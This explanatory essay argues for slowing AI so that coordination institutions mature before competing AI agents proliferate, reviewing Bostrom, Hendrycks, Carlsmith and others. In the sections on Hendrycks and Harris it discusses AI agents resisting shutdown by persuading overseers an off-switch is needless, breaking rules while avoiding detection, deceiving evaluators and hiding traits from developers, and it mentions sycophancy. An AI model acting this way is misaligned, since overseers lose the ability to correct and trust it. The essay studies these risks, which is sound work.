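# Slowing AI so that coordination institutions mature before AI agents proliferate

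## The argument and where it comes from

One argument for slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is that governments and companies should accept real losses from delay so that rules binding all the main powers are in place before large numbers of AI systems compete with one another. Such rules take years to negotiate and longer to enforce. Meanwhile, companies and governments are building AI systems that act largely on their own, and great numbers of them may soon compete for customers, money and military advantage. If that competition begins before the rules are in place, it may determine which kinds of AI system prevail and what sort of world they make, with a result that almost no one would have chosen and no one can easily undo.

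An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, a system told to cut a firm's freight bill is an agent if it compares carriers, writes to them, signs contracts and disputes the invoices, whereas a program that only answers a question about freight prices is not. *Proliferation* means growth in the number of AI agents and of the separate parties who run them, to the point where no one party can recall them. Ownership matters as much as number, because a company can switch off a million agents on its own servers, but no single party can switch off the same million if they belong to ten thousand owners in eighty countries.

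*Selection* is the process by which variants become more common because people keep, copy or fund them more often, whether or not anyone wants them to spread. It can happen without genes. Suppose that one in a hundred agents closes deals by slightly misleading the other side. Firms see only the closed deals, so they copy these agents without intending to choose deceptive ones, and the agents' numbers double each quarter relative to the rest. After seven quarters, they make up more than half of all agents.

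A *coordination institution* is a standing arrangement, such as a treaty body or an inspection regime, through which competitors limit what each may do. A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development or deployment, and a *pause* is a slowdown that completely stops a stated activity for a time. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts measures that aim at slowness itself as slowing AI, but also rules that require safety before a particular development, because such rules imply slower progress too. By the same reasoning, a law that forbids some class of AI agent until an inspectorate exists is a slowdown.

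### Bostrom's essay of 2004

The worry about selection is older than AI agents. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, circulated a draft in 2001 and published it as *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). The paper argues against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution will probably keep leading somewhere good because it has produced ever more complex and capable creatures and human societies have recently grown richer and longer-lived. Bostrom answered that this record may owe much to luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, observers would still find themselves on one of the rest, with a history of unbroken progress behind them. He added that even if progress was inevitable until now, the trend can reverse, and he gave two scenarios in which it does.

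In the scenario Bostrom named the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to upload minds by scanning brains and running them as software, and some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload that outsources its arithmetic, its language and finally the decisions about its own life works more cheaply than one that does these things itself. Uploads that keep their faculties become hobbyists, like people who grow their own vegetables, and fall behind those that outsource. The result may be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objected that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He did not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thought that what a mind is made of makes no fundamental moral difference.

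In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives but most of what makes it worth having disappears. Humans enjoy humour, love, games, art and friendship because the inclination to them once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. The workers who multiply fastest may be those who do only drudgery aimed at "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

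Both stories sound far-fetched, and Bostrom gave no probability for either. He took them seriously because people today don't live in the way selection would favor. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and hardly anyone does. Humans also reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child needs some fifteen years to mature. The world economy has therefore long grown faster than the population, which allowed average incomes to rise. Digital minds, whether uploads or AIs, can be copied almost instantly, and the copies need no childhood. Bostrom wrote that a population of uploads could double in days or less. A population that doubled every week would grow from one to more than four quadrillion within a year, and no economy grows that fast. Unless society limited copying, average income would fall until frequent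 copying became unaffordable.

Bostrom also considered a hopeful reply, that art and play might survive because, like a peacock's tail, they are signals that are hard to fake. He could not rule this out, but he doubted it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and digital minds may reproduce without sex. Auditors might one day certify a mind's qualities more efficiently than any display could. And some hard-to-fake signals have no value in themselves, such as the public destruction of wealth at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in north-west America.

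One remedy is to prevent the harmful kinds of mind from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying errors, but new kinds also come from growth, learning and the recombination of modules, and some people alive today would gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if it paid. Bostrom called this remedy a non-starter except as a supplement. The alternative is to change the conditions that determine which types spread, which he called modifying the fitness function. A society could ban outsourcing or, more cheaply, tax it and subsidise the minds that keep their consciousness and pastimes.

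Markets alone would probably not do this, even if most people wanted the result. The more productive minds could rob the others or bend the law in their favour, and values could drift from one generation to the next. The survival of worthwhile minds is also a public good, so each person has reason to leave the effort to others even though everyone would like the outcome.

One country cannot do this alone either, and the later argument depends on this point. A state that taxes its most productive minds gives up output, so states without such a tax grow faster, and selection then acts among states. If two states start with equal output and one grows at 10 percent a year and the other at 8, after a century the slower one has about 14 percent of their combined output. Bostrom added that a state that foresaw this decline might drop its policy at once, so the effects of selection could appear long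 before selection was complete. Only a singleton, an authority with no outside competitor, escapes this pressure. He concluded that if the fitness landscape is bad by default, only a singleton can avert the disaster, but he said there was no strong reason to assume or reject that premise.

He did not propose slowing AI, and he called the choice of present policies a separate question. He comes closest to discussing delay in a footnote, which says that a singleton could put off large-scale space colonisation until it had the technology to keep itself stable. That delay would come after coordination was already in place, whereas the argument for slowing AI asks for delay so that coordination can form.

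### What a singleton is

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A world government is only one kind of singleton. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. It could also be a moral code that enforces itself. If enough agents could tell who followed the code and treated those followers better, the rest would find it in their interest to join. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain many different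 agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, and might only enforce a few background conditions. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, but a singleton can also be bad, and it would have no rival to check or replace it.

In a decade or two, governments might build a treaty body that inspects data centres and limits what AI agents may do. This would fall well short of Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, because the members would still tax, arm and compete in every matter that the treaty left out. Assadi makes the gap look smaller in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, which discusses how to prevent an *evolutionary future*, his term for a future that competition sets in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He lists three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders over attackers.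 Part of the difference from Bostrom is in terminology, because Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. The remaining question is whether an agreement about AI alone would be enough, or whether selection would continue through whatever the agreement did not cover.

Timing also matters because, according to Assadi, competition can change what the competitors want. A later generation might gain the power to stop competing and choose its future, but it would choose with values that competition had already altered. Bostrom believes that a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. If it forms after a long period of selection, it may protect whatever values selection has left.

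### The five premises

With a claim about timing and a claim about cost added, the argument has five premises:

1. Uncoordinated competition among many AI agents selects for traits that almost no one would choose.
2. Once AI agents have proliferated, this is very hard to reverse.
3. At the present pace, AI agents will proliferate before adequate coordination institutions exist.
4. A feasible slowdown would yield stronger institutions.
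5. The gain from those institutions exceeds the costs of the slowdown.

If premise 1 is false, the other premises may all be true and still give no reason for delay. There would be no danger for the institutions to prevent, so the gain in premise 5 would shrink to whatever other good they did. *The Selfish Machine* describes one way premise 1 could be false. It compares evolution under human direction to domestication, and disputes Dan Hendrycks's view that natural selection will give AI systems drives for dominance and self-preservation.

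Premise 2 is the reason institutions must be ready before agents spread. If people could recall agents after they had spread, governments could wait to see what harm they did and then write better-informed rules. Premise 3 might still be a correct forecast, but it would matter little, because the delay would do little harm.

If premise 3 is false, adequate institutions will arrive in time without help, so the slowdown in premise 4 is not needed to secure them. This could happen if agents spread slowly or governments move fast. To be adequate, institutions must change which agents earn the most for their owners. Talks and signed agreements that no one checks do not change this. A rule begins to do so when *verification* works, meaning that each party can check that the others keep the agreement, and when someone can enforce the rule even against a major power.

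The worst case is that the first three premises hold but premise 4 fails. Agents then spread too early and do lasting damage, and a slowdown only postpones it, either because governments waste the time or because no slowdown they would accept is long enough. Premise 5 fails too, because the slowdown would still do harm without bringing the intended benefit. Premise 5 can also fail by itself, since a slowdown might strengthen institutions in valuable ways and still not be worth years of forgone medicines and income.

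### Time for institutions and time for alignment research

The more familiar reason for slowing AI is to give *alignment research* more time. This is the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a halt that would hold off superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the critical alignment problems are solved. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts a future under one dominant AI, or singleton, with one with many competing AIs, gives the same reason when it discusses the singleton. Nearly everything would then depend on the values the winning AI's makers gave it, and slowing the race gives alignment research a chance to catch up.

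On the alignment view, the danger lies inside a single system, and rivals matter mainly because they make its builders hurry. On the institutional view, it lies in the relations between systems and between their owners. The work needed also differs, since a company with a secure lead could use it for alignment research without asking anyone's permission, but no company can build a treaty by itself. A slowdown for alignment would end when researchers have a method that works, while a slowdown for institutions would end when rules bind the strongest powers.

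Solving alignment would not settle the matter. Suppose a thousand rival trading firms have perfectly obedient agents, and every owner would like a person to review each large contract, which takes a day. If all the firms keep the review, each earns 100. A firm that drops it while the others keep it answers customers a day sooner and earns 130. If every firm drops it, none has a speed advantage, unreviewed mistakes cost money, and each earns 90. A firm that kept the review while the others dropped it would earn 60. Each firm therefore earns more by dropping the review, whatever the others do, but all of them end up earning less than if they had all kept it.

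Owners then face the same choice about spending limits and about whether to let agents hire and instruct other agents or make copies. Owners who hold back lose business to those who do not. After enough rounds, the most common agents are those with the widest powers and the least supervision, even though no agent disobeyed anyone and no owner wanted this result.

It is fair to object that this is alignment with the wrong party, since an agent that cared about humanity at large might refuse to join the race. But owners decide which agents to run, and they will replace an agent that turns down profitable orders with one that accepts them unless a rule obliges every rival to use the cautious kind, and such a rule is a coordination institution. A better objection is that capable and obedient agents might help their owners negotiate and keep such a rule. Assadi mentions AI assistants as a possible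 aid to bargaining between states. If agents did help in this way, progress on alignment would help the institutions mature sooner and weaken premise 3.

Although the two purposes are distinct, coordination in turn requires some success in controlling agents. Owners can promise to respect a limit only if their agents follow instructions, so a treaty among people who cannot control their own systems would achieve little.

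*The singularity as cognitive decoupling* (2023) makes the stronger claim that evolution works against humans whether or not alignment succeeds, because AIs can copy themselves using almost no resources, share parts of their minds and sustain vast populations. Those traits are good reason to expect fast selection among AIs, but they are much weaker evidence about its direction, which depends on who does the copying and what they reward. In the trading firm example, the owners do the copying, and a rule that changed their rewards would change the outcome.

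### Who holds which part of the argument

None of these writers defends all five premises. The full chain is a reconstruction from parts that different people built for different purposes.

Premise 1 draws on Bostrom's 2004 essay and Assadi's work, which both treat it as a possibility that deserves weight. Neither compares how soon agents might spread with how soon institutions might develop. Assadi is hard to cite in support of the later premises, because he warns that attempts to prevent an evolutionary future may achieve little and may raise other risks, including global tyranny.

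Support for premise 4 comes mostly from people who fear extinction through loss of control, and whose arguments rely little or not at all on selection among competing agents. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for avoiding human extinction, would first prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then build international institutions stable enough to survive geopolitical rivalry. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* of its AI governance work proposes a similar sequence on a shorter timescale. A brief pause gives governments time to set up a lasting moratorium, which in turn gives time to solve the safety problems and adapt to advanced AI. *The Scramble* recommends a quick, imperfect deal between the United States and China to allow time to develop better means of verification. All three use delay to produce institutions, as premise 4 requires, but for a different purpose, which is to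 stop anyone from building a particular kind of system.

Some proposals mix the two purposes. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants to halt training of the most powerful models until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* gives governments' lack of time to deal with policy as one reason for slowing down, along with loss of control, concentrated power and job losses.

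In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the institution comes before the slowdown. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do almost all the work people do.) Countries would set up a joint project with at least a short monopoly on building AGI, and the monopoly would let the project slow down, perhaps for a few months at a time. If the institution has to come first, premise 4 reverses cause and effect.

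In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which schedule would be best for people who already exist, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Under many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment. For readers who give weight only to people now alive, this counts against a long slowdown, and so against premise 5. But Bostrom notes in the online version that he set aside the perspective that aims to minimise existential risk regardless of who bears it. His 2004 essay takes that perspective, so the 2026 paper does not answer its argument.

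## Why competing AI agents might need rules in advance

Premise 1 claims that selection will act on AI agents and that it will favour traits almost no one would choose. The evidence for the first claim is strong. Most of the dispute is about the direction of selection, which is much harder to predict.

### The conditions for selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970: members of a population differ from one another, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. Where all three hold, the successful variants become more common.

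AI agents easily meet the conditions for natural selection. Two firms that rent the same AI model will give it different instructions, tools, spending limits and amounts of supervision, so their agents will differ. Software can be copied exactly, so a new agent inherits whatever its owner leaves unchanged. Owners also run more of the agents that earn money and shut down those that lose it.

Imitation among users can be enough to cause selection among AI agents, without anyone breeding them. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who each choose a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and give it a general attitude. Users who do badly imitate users who do well. Over 2,000 generations, the population settled into fluctuations around a stable mix of types, and no single type took over.

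### Hendrycks's case

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selection will favour AIs that act against human interests. In his optimistic scenario, a single trustworthy laboratory discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody develops a rival, so its researchers' intentions shape nearly every agent in the world. He considers this highly improbable. In his other scenario, many companies adapt many models to their own purposes, and competition determines which adaptations spread.

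The companies give their agents goals and side-constraints, which limit how the agents may pursue those goals. A responsible firm tells its agents not to break the law, while a less responsible one tells them not to get caught. The less responsible firm's agents can do everything the others can, and sometimes more, so they do better on average.

Supervision shrinks at the same time. Overseers check an agent's work carefully, find nothing to correct for months, and stop checking. A firm whose AI has written good advertisements from detailed briefs for a year finds it more efficient to ask simply for another campaign. An agent may need a bank account, control over other AIs, and the power to hire and fire to carry out vague tasks like this. Firms that refuse to grant these powers fall behind. Agents that are hard to switch off also last longer, and an agent can become hard to switch off by,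 for instance, persuading its overseers that an off-switch is a needless liability.

Hendrycks calls these traits selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts any trait as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps engineers build more intelligent successors that people understand less well is selfish by this definition, whatever it intends. Selfishness in this broad sense is easier to predict but also less alarming than the word suggests.

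The weakest step is the claim that an agent with more options does better, which is true only if nobody penalises it for having them. If a bank learned that a supplier's agents broke the law whenever they could get away with it, the bank might switch suppliers, and an insurer might charge the supplier more. Whether weak constraints help an agent compete therefore depends on how well outsiders can see its constraints and how they respond.

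### Counting generations

Hendrycks also argues that selection depends on "the number of generations that pass" rather than absolute time, and that several AI generations could fit into minutes. The argument about timing rests on this point.

Suppose that 1 percent of agents have an unwanted trait, and that these agents leave 10 percent more copies per generation than the rest. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The trait reaches half the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48 generations. It has reached only 9 percent of agents after 24 generations, but reaches 91 percent by generation 72.

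The calendar time depends entirely on how long a generation lasts:

| Length of a generation | Time to reach half of all agents | Share after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 4 years | 99.9% |
| Three months | 12 years | 31% |
| One year | 48 years | 2.6% |

If governments needed ten years to build an inspection regime, inspectors would find the trait in nearly every agent in the first case and in one in forty in the last.

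A generation here is one round in which owners copy some agents, alter some of the copies and drop the agents that did badly, not the release of a new model. Owners can rewrite instructions and permissions every week while the underlying model stays the same, so halting the training of larger models would remove one source of variation without slowing the generations. To gain time, a slowdown has to reduce either the rate of copying with variation or the advantage that the unwanted trait brings. Halving the advantage to 5 percent raises the number of generations to 94, which gains nearly as much time as making every generation twice as long.

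A badly chosen slowdown could even help the trait spread. Assadi observes that technology has recently changed too fast for selection among institutions and practices to finish, because what works at one level of technology may not work at the next. The same could be true of agents. If new technology changed which traits were advantageous every 12 generations, a trait with a 10 percent advantage would grow only from 1 percent to 3 percent before losing that advantage. A slowdown that froze the technology but allowed unlimited copying would give the trait more time to spread. This applies mainly to traits that suit one kind of technology. Willingness to cut corners is probably an advantage at many levels of technology, so rapid progress would give little protection against it.

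### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that dog breeding meets them too and has produced meek, obedient animals. People kill or refuse to breed from dogs that attack them, so in many breeds aggression makes a dog less likely to have offspring. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, where nobody decides which variants reproduce. People still decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw, so these systems are domesticated.

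Suppose that developers in the numerical example find the unwanted trait and remove it from some of its carriers in each generation. They can cancel a 10 percent advantage by correcting one carrier in eleven, because 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If they correct more than that, the trait dies out. If they correct only one in twenty, it settles at 45 percent of agents. Correcting a fairly small share of carriers can therefore eliminate a trait with a fairly large advantage, provided that developers want to remove it and can recognise it.

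They may not want to. The trading firms in the earlier example dropped human review because doing so was profitable, and breeders keep dogs that win. Boudry and Friederich themselves say that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Some people breed dogs for viciousness, and an army that selected its AI systems for lethality would also be domesticating them.

Developers may also fail to recognise selfishness, which an AI that understood the selection criteria might hide. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish AI would do this, so the objection is circular. This is a good answer to the worry about deliberate concealment, but a trait can also spread unnoticed because it is linked to something that owners want.

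*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) simulates a market in which 20 agents, each with slightly different written instructions, sell answers to arithmetic problems. When an agent goes bankrupt, the experimenters copy the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents, alter them, and give them to a replacement. The agents developed undesirable traits that the market did not directly reward. Biologists call such traits correlated, meaning that they change together because they share a mechanism. The experimenters designed the simulation to produce this effect, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it would.

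Boudry and Friederich also point to competitive industries that have become safer. Flying is much safer than it used to be, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become safer as well. But Boudry and Friederich give regulation and liability law part of the credit, and premise 1 is about competition without adequate rules. Their examples are better evidence that rules can make competition safe than that competition is safe without them. Airline passengers and crew also face the danger themselves, whereas an AI agent's owner may suffer none of the harm the agent does to strangers.

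The history of farming shows that people can control each act of selection without controlling the overall result. Farmers decided which seeds to sow and which animals to breed, but nobody controlled the spread of farming. As Assadi recounts, farming communities could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Farming spread even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

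The domestication argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AIs will acquire an animal's drive for dominance while people control their copying. Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs would be gravely dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for resources. Premise 1 does not depend on a drive for dominance, because it concerns any trait that almost no one would choose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AIs submissive, or sycophantic. Sycophantic AIs would be less dangerous than domineering ones, but few people would choose a world in which most advice came from them.

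### The demand for a model

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had argued in words where biologists and economists would use a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, published on Marginal Revolution, he asked for a model with two features. The first is that people, at least early on, will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants. The second is that owners can use what economists call principal-agent contracts, which reward an agent so that it serves its employer even though its aims differ. Owners would stop investing in AIs that did no useful work, and those AIs would die out.

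A contract between owner and agent does not change the rivalry between owners, so it would not have helped the trading firms. The other feature is more promising, and a recent model includes something like it. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) describes AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each AI gets. That amount is the AI's fitness. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no lineage returns to an earlier design.

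Harris begins with the Price equation, a standard result in biology that divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, which is the effect of selection. The other is the average difference between parents and offspring, which is the effect of mutation or redesign. In the example of the unwanted trait, the 10 percent advantage belongs to the selection part, and the developers' corrections belong to the redesign part. Biological mutations are mostly small and random, but an AI may make large, deliberate changes when it redesigns its successor, so the redesign part can outweigh selection.

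Fitness therefore need not rise. If every AI had only one possible successor, there would be no alternatives to select from, and each AI could be less fit than the last. Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has a fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself.

Harris's result about deception bears most directly on Cowen's point. If an AI can gain fitness by fooling its evaluators, selection favours deception as well as usefulness, and some of the AIs that please people will do so by deceiving them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would help against flattery and fraud, but it would not help the trading firms, whose profits could be measured objectively and whose agents deceived nobody. The model also has a single fitness function and no communication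 between AIs, so it offers little evidence about competition between owners.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) more directly addresses which AI types selection favors. In its model, AI types differ in their "aligned share", a number from 0 to 1, and occasional shocks change how fast they grow. If a type grows by a factor x₁ in a generation with a shock and x₂ in any other, the logarithm of its population changes by S log x₁ + (K − S) log x₂ over K generations with S shocks. Because growth multiplies across generations, a few severe shocks can cancel the growth of many good generations.

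In one of the paper's simulations, shocks strike in about one generation in twenty. In an invented example with the same rate, a reckless type of agent grows by 10 percent in an ordinary generation and loses half its number in a shock, while a cautious type always grows by 6 percent. After 100 generations with five shocks, the reckless type has multiplied about 267 times and the cautious type about 339 times, even though the cautious type grew more slowly in 95 of those generations. Caution has this advantage only if reckless agents and their owners bear the losses they cause, so governments that rescue failing firms would weaken it.

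The outcome also depends on chance. Across 1,000 random sequences of shocks, selection carried the aligned share past the model's required level within ten human generations in some runs but not in others. Neither model justifies Hendrycks's confidence or the opposite view that selection will turn out well without intervention.

### Copying the winner's strategy

Even if the most ruthless strategy always wins, agents with ruthless values may not. A patient agent that cares about art or human welfare can behave exactly like its most ruthless rival until the competition ends, then use the resources it has won for what it cares about. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, selection favours neither good values nor bad ones, because both lead to the same behaviour during the competition.

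In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined where the assumption fails. He first set aside what he calls negative-sum dynamics, in which competition leaves all the competitors worse off than some available alternative. Arms races and the case of the trading firms are examples. All the parties would prefer to stop, so an agreement they can trust solves the problem.

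The harder cases involve rivals whose values give them an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something could not copy this strategy without destroying what it was competing for. It also could not bargain with the locust, because the locust values the race itself.

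Even when competition doesn't involve galaxies, agents may be at a disadvantage if they refuse to lie or steal, or if they have to protect fragile human beings. A firm that checks whether each new agent still has the values of the last must pay for the checks, while a rival that doesn't care what its agents come to value saves the money. An agent that stops to consider whether its strategy is cruel may lose to one that doesn't.

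A treaty among willing members is enough for an arms race, but institutions would have to impose a rule against locusts on parties that reject it. Carlsmith finds this frightening because the power to prevent some kinds of agent could become totalitarian or end growth and experiment. He compares it to the god Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of such constraint. He also allows that a world of locusts might keep some good things, such as consciousness, if every sufficiently intelligent mind has it. One commenter on the talk thought the danger was smaller, and put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at about 80 percent.

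Carlsmith's distinction gives the clearest reason to make rules for AI agents in advance. As long as no powerful party values expansion for its own sake, negotiators give up little by banning the creation of agents that do. Once such agents, or owners who share their values, hold a large part of the world's wealth, the same ban requires either their consent or enough force to overcome them.

### When competition preserves values

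Beren Millidge doubts that intense competition removes everything but ruthlessness. In a December 2025 talk, he pointed to plankton, which compete fiercely for the same sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean but remain very diverse. Organisms specialise because energy spent on one ability is not available for another, and each new species creates openings for others.

An agent's success may also depend on how common its type already is, an effect biologists call frequency-dependent selection. When one species does very well, others evolve to counter it and its advantage shrinks. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that biologists have used this idea to explain honest signalling and human cooperation, and asks which parts of the theory carry over to AI agents. The example of the unwanted trait ignored this effect by fixing the advantage at 10 percent. Suppose the trait is a habit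 of misleading trading partners, and that by the time 40 percent of agents have it, all agents check whatever they are told. The habit then no longer helps, so it stops spreading at 40 percent instead of reaching half.

Millidge argues that human values came from competition. Groups whose members cooperate beat isolated individuals, and kindness, friendship and anger at cheats help hold groups together. Competition produces such values only when the parties have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, can communicate, can punish cheats and remember past dealings. They must also be unable to calculate everything, because a creature that cannot work out each time whether theft would benefit it does better with a firm rule against stealing. In Millidge's view, such rules are much of what people mean by values.

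AIs may not meet these conditions. Some may become far more powerful than others, and some may calculate so well that they need no firm rules. They could also merge, which would undermine any theory that assumes separate agents. But Millidge thinks AIs might cooperate much better than people, because they may be able to inspect one another's thoughts and remember every past betrayal.

Commenters on the talk replied that AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, though a world of only corporations would be dead. This reply is strong because Millidge gives good reasons to expect trust and variety among competing AIs, but weaker reasons to expect that people will have a place among them. Some of his conditions also depend on rules. An owner can retire an agent caught cheating and relaunch it under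 a new name, so reputation works only if something like a public register ties agents to their owners.

### How much coordination would be enough

Assadi describes three safeguards against an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same by agreement. For example, in the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, limited their licences, drew lots for fishing spots, moved along one spot each day and policed the system themselves. A strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its competitors, as the people of the Andaman Islands could until ships were able to reach them.

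If competition will shape the future unless one of these safeguards exists, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Assadi gives no figures, but suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a world government, a 40 percent chance of strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 30 percent chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 29 percent. Assadi notes that this kind of estimate assumes humanity survives and keeps control of its AIs. If there is a 10 percent chance that this assumption is false, the estimate falls to about 26 percent.

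The 29 percent estimate is a lower bound because a world government might exist and still fail to restrain competition. A future that nobody chose could turn out well, so the estimate is not the chance of a catastrophe. Anyone who dismisses the danger has to be very confident in at least one safeguard. If the other two figures stay the same, raising the chance of strong coordination from 40 to 60 percent lowers the estimate from 29 percent to about 20 percent. Getting it below 5 percent takes a 90 percent chance of strong coordination.

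Coordination can be weak even when most owners of agents take part. Suppose that the owners of 95 percent of all agents obey a rule that puts their agents at a disadvantage, while the other 5 percent of agents ignore it and gain 10 percent per generation relative to the rest. The outsiders' agents become the majority after 31 generations, or a little over two and a half years if generations are monthly. To prevent this without bringing everyone in, the members have to remove the advantage of breaking the rule, for example by refusing to trade with agents that no inspector has certified. If that refusal cancelled the outsiders' whole advantage, their share would stay at 5 percent.

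## How hard the spread of AI agents is to reverse

Premise 2 is that once AI agents have proliferated, their spread is very hard to reverse. For example, members of an agreement can shut out the owners of 5 percent of all agents by refusing to deal with them, but they could hardly do this to the owners of 60 percent.

Premise 1 concerns which traits prevail, so reversing the spread would only require replacing agents that have unwanted traits with agents that lack them. A society that depended completely on AI agents could still swap reckless agents for inspected ones, much as a carmaker can recall one faulty model while everyone else keeps driving. Some of the evidence for premise 2 suggests only that people will find it hard to live without agents, which is less of an obstacle to replacing some agents than to switching them all off.

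### Four kinds of irreversibility

*Technical* irreversibility means nobody can find and delete all the copies. The clearest example is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The developer can take the file off its website but cannot delete the copies other people have already made.

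*Economic* irreversibility means that firms and states depend on agents too heavily to give them up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how the gradual delegation that Hendrycks predicted in 2023 could become permanent. Business speeds up until only AI systems can keep pace with it, and people lose the skills needed to take over again. Armed forces face the same pressure, because an army without AI would be no match for an army with it. This is a forecast, but the loss of skills is easy to check against ordinary experience. An insurer that replaces fifty claims clerks with agents can rehire most of them after a year. After ten years the clerks have retired and nobody has trained successors, so going back costs far more, even if the agents have not improved.

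*Political* irreversibility means that the owners of agents, or the agents themselves, successfully resist limits. Suppose a limit would cost each of 10,000 owners $1 million a year and benefit each of 100 million other people by $200. The public gains $20 billion and the owners lose $10 billion, so the limit is worth having. But each owner has good reason to hire lobbyists, while few of the others will spend an evening campaigning for $200. The same limit meets less opposition before agents spread, because most future owners don't know they will be owners.

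The last kind is irreversibility *of values*, where people could still reverse course but no longer want to. Competition can cause this by changing what the competitors want, as Assadi points out. This kind is the hardest to judge, because a change of mind may be an improvement. Hardly anyone today wants to reverse the spread of electricity, for example, and few people see that as a problem. People's approval of agents is evidence that the agents are good if it came from seeing their advice turn out well. It is very weak evidence if owners kept copying whichever agents flattered their users most, because the approval would then be a product of that selection.

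### Four cases

The four kinds can come apart, as a comparison of four cases shows. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Case | Deleting the copies | Doing without them | Overcoming resistance | Still wanting to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million agents in one company's data centres | Easy | Hard if customers rely on them | Hard: one rich owner | Harder after years of daily use |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Close to impossible | Easy while other models exist | Moderate: many scattered users | Little affected |
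| Unlicensed agents on rented machines | Possible once found | Easy | Easy: no lawful owner | Little affected |
| Agents with legal rights to property | Fairly easy | Hard | Very hard | Hard |

A company that runs a million agents can stop them all with one instruction, but it may be the least likely operator to do so. If hospitals book operations and shops order stock through its agents, a government that ordered a shutdown would face opposition from the company, its customers and the people those customers serve. A downloaded model is harder to withdraw because nobody can delete every copy, but a user who had to stop running it could usually switch to another model within a day.

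Unlicensed agents on rented machines are the case most like crime. The firms renting out the machines can cut the agents off, but must find them first, and the agents or their operators may move to a host in a country where the authorities don't look for them. The agents have few defenders, because an owner who objected would be admitting to an offence.

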